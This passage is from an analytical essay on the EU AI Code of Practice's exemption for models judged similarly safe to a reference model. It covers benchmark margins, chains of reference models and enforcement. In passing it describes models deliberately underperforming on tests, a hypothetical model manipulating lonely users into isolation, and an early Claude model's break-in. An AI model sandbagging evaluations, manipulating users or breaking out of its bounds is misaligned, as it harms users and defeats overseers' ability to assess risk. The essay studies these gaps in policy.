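The condition about knowledge is also generous, because the chapter assumes that a provider knows enough about every model it developed. That assumption can be wrong. Anthropic, for instance, did not discover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August 2026. The requirement for another company's model is demanding, since the provider must have all the information it would need to run the full process, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

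### Comparing the new model with the reference

For a given systemic risk, a new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three further conditions:

- After identifying the risks, the provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk.
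- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

The benchmarks measure only capabilities, which are what a model can do, and not propensities, which are what it tends to do. They work like a one-sided regression oracle that accepts any score up to the old one. This makes sense for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a model's capabilities limit how much it can help an attacker. But a weak model that answers every dangerous question may do more harm than a strong one that refuses, so the comparison has to include safeguards.

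Capability scores are much weaker evidence about manipulation or loss of control. A model that does worse on science questions may be more inclined to deceive people or resist correction. It may also score badly because it recognizes the test and deliberately underperforms. The chapter counts this as deception. It requires the benchmarks to meet its evaluation standards, which include minimizing this risk, and doesn't let providers rely on the quicker checks it allows during development. But deliberate underperformance is difficult to minimize, and any that remains makes the new model look safer.

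A model's propensities therefore enter the comparison mainly through the requirement that the provider know of no dangerous difference. Suppose a company's model from June 2025 gradually persuades lonely users to stop seeing their friends, and nobody has noticed. The company trains a smaller model partly on the older one's responses, and the new model picks up the same habit. The new model scores lower on every benchmark and raises no new scenario, and the company knows of no dangerous difference, so the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer with regard to manipulation. An outside evaluator might have discovered the habit, but the company no longer needs to appoint one for that risk.

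Suppose the company trains a model that has lost the habit but is much better at mathematics. This model is safer in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't qualify because its general capabilities are too high. This error is much less harmful than the false alarm from the shop's stored fee test, because its only consequence is that the company must do the full review.

### Two margins that pull in opposite directions

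A new model's scores may exceed the reference model's by a "negligible margin of error", and the provider may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The provider must also allow for measurement errors and missing information with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", which makes it harder for the model to qualify. The chapter gives no figure for either margin.

A calculation shows why the choice matters. Say that two equally capable models each answer about 70 percent of questions correctly, and that the provider tests them on separate sets of 400 questions. The standard error of each score is

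√(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

and the standard error of the difference between the scores is about 3.2 points. A measured tie is therefore compatible with the new model being as much as six points better. To be 95 percent confident that it isn't better at all, the provider would need to see it score more than five points below the reference. An equally capable model would do so only about one time in twenty.

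A strict safety margin would thus exclude most near-identical models, which the rule suits best, while a loose margin of error would let in stronger models. Longer tests reduce this conflict, because using 40,000 questions instead of 400 lowers the standard error of the difference to about 0.3 points. But a test that long may no longer be a "light-weight" benchmark.

### What the status excuses

The best-known exemption is from testing by independent outsiders before release, but the chapter contains several others:

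| Normal duty | Effect of the status | Risks the status must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Have independent external evaluators test the model before release (Appendix 3.5) | No external test needed | The risk in question |
| Give external evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5) | No such access needed | The risk in question |
| Send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if the model is among the provider's most capable (Measure 7.6) | No routine update needed | Every identified risk |
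| Publish a summary of the Model Report where necessary for managing systemic risks (Measure 10.2) | No summary needed | Not specified |
| Publish a summary of the company's overall safety framework, again where necessary (Measure 10.2) | No summary needed if all the company's models have the status | Not specified |

As the blanks in the last column show, the wording doesn't settle whether a provider can withhold the summary if its model is similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The better interpretation is that the model must have the status for every identified risk, since it would make little sense for a favorable comparison on one risk to keep the assessment of another from the public.

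The provider still has to identify risks, decide whether they are acceptable, monitor the model and report serious incidents. Before release, it also has to send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies its choice of reference model and its claim of similarity. It must update the report if events undermine the safety argument, even when it is exempt from routine updates.

It is less clear how far the provider may reduce its own testing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might write the rule into its policy. Under that policy, the developer could run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model "remains within established bounds". The chapter has no explicit exemption from internal evaluations, although it states that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. METR warns that its example may not fully comply with the Code. The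 example is stricter than the chapter on another point, because it includes differences in architecture and deployment among those that could disqualify a model.

The Code uses a separate comparison for security. A provider doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Comparing capabilities makes sense here because a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. The comparison doesn't assume that the free model is safe.

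### Whether an excused model can become a reference

Suppose model A has completed the full process, model B has qualified by comparison with A, and the provider now wants to use B as the reference for model C. If B came out after July 2025, it can be a reference only if it has also completed the full process. The text can be read either way on whether qualifying by comparison counts as completing that process.

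The chapter requires the full process before every release, and its wording implies that a model with exemptions, such as B, has not completed that process. When a reference model loses its status, the chapter requires the provider to complete the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process for any model that relied on it. This stricter reading also fits the chapter's instruction to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. One could still argue that B completed the process, because its provider did everything the chapter required in B's case.

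The choice makes little difference if C is no more capable than A, because the provider can compare the two directly. But if each comparison tolerates an extra point on a benchmark, the fifth successive model could score five points above A under the lenient interpretation, just as small changes can accumulate along a chain of medical device predicates. Under the strict interpretation, every model has to stay within one point of a reference that qualified in its own right. A provider that wants to exceed that limit can put a later model through the full process, including external evaluation, and use it as the new reference.

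Even under the strict interpretation, models from before July 2025 can serve as references without having completed the process. A chain that starts with one of these models can have only one link, but that first model may never have had the assessment that the Code now requires.

### When a reference loses its status

If a reference loses its status, the provider has six months, for each model that relied on it, to find another safe reference or to treat the model as subject to the whole Code and complete the parts of the review it had skipped. This improves on the American rules for medical devices, under which withdrawing a predicate doesn't cancel later clearances.

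The chapter doesn't list the events that end a reference's status. The obvious one is new evidence that its risks are unacceptable, and the provider appears to be the first to judge whether they are. Suppose Anthropic had excused a smaller model from outside testing for loss of control by comparing it with Opus 4.6. If the discovery in August 2026 had ended Opus 4.6's status as a reference for that risk, Anthropic would have had until February 2027 to find another reference or finish the review. Six months is a long time in this industry, where Anthropic went from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5 in about four.

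The provider has six months to complete the skipped work, but other duties can take effect sooner. The chapter's definition of a "similar model" includes reference models, and it lists a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. The provider must make that update within a reasonable time. If the model's own risks are no longer acceptable, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it as necessary, even during the six months.

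Replacing the reference is the weaker of the two remedies. If the old reference failed because of the company's training method, another of its models may well have the same fault. The replacement also needs to be free of reasonable grounds for concern, so a careful provider would check it for that fault before relying on it, but a less careful one could choose a model that nobody has checked.

### The case for the rule

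Full evaluations take time and scarce expertise. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. If a company offers a model in three sizes and has outsiders test each for the four main risks, a single team would need 240 business days for the 12 evaluations. Testing only the largest model would take 80. The two smaller models are often less capable versions of the same design, so the other 160 days might be better spent on a model that nobody understands yet.

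The expected number of models strengthens this argument. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They would prefer the Commission to narrow the scope of the obligations, for example by updating the threshold. Until it does, excusing near-identical models from repeated study helps keep the work manageable.

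The rule also gives providers a reason to be thorough, because a provider that assesses its strongest model properly can use the result for weaker ones. It applies to each risk separately, so a provider can't use evidence about cyberattacks to skip testing a model for manipulation. These are good reasons to keep some version of the rule. They apply best to reference models that have completed the full process, and hardly at all to those that qualify by date, because there may be no earlier study to reuse.

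### Drafting, criticism and enforcement

The idea changed during drafting. In the third draft, from March 2025, providers committed to considering "safe originator models" when analyzing risks. They also had to obtain independent external assessments before release unless a model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". An earlier version of METR's example framework had a section called "Safely derived models". These names suggest that the drafters first had in mind new models built from already assessed models.

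The final rule doesn't require the new model to be derived from the reference model. This makes the rule more flexible but weakens the inference from the reference model's safety to the new model's. A compressed copy of a model will probably keep most of its tendencies, while a model with the same scores but different training may not. A provider should treat a major difference in training as a reason for doubt, but the chapter doesn't list training method among the differences the provider has to compare.

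The drafters had also written in the European Commission's third draft that the Code should avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A capability score is a proxy for risk, and a poor one when the risk depends mainly on a model's propensities. The drafters could fairly reply that the score is a necessary first check, supplemented by the other conditions. That reply would be more convincing if the required benchmarks included a few tests of deception and manipulation.

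CSET considers the chapter far more rigorous than the industry's existing practice, but says the limited requirement to publish summaries significantly reduces public scrutiny. The exemption is narrower than CSET's description suggests. CSET describes it as covering models that pose no more risk than others already on the EU market, but the provider has to name a qualifying reference model that it knows well. CSET's criticism of the publication requirement is sound, because a model that qualifies for every risk can reach the public without an independent test or a published summary explaining why it didn't need such a test.

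The AI Office is then the main outside check, so its capacity matters. The chairs praised its staff but recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. The office also chairs a Signatory Taskforce for applying the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to decide whether a model with exemptions can become a reference.

The European Commission promised that for the first year after 2 August 2025, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the Act's obligations for these models with fines. Outsiders will find it hard to follow how the comparison rule works in practice, because providers explain their use of it in reports to the AI Office, which they may not have to summarize publicly. If a reference model proves dangerous, the AI Office should be able to use those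 reports to find the models that relied on it, but the people using those models may not know they are affected.
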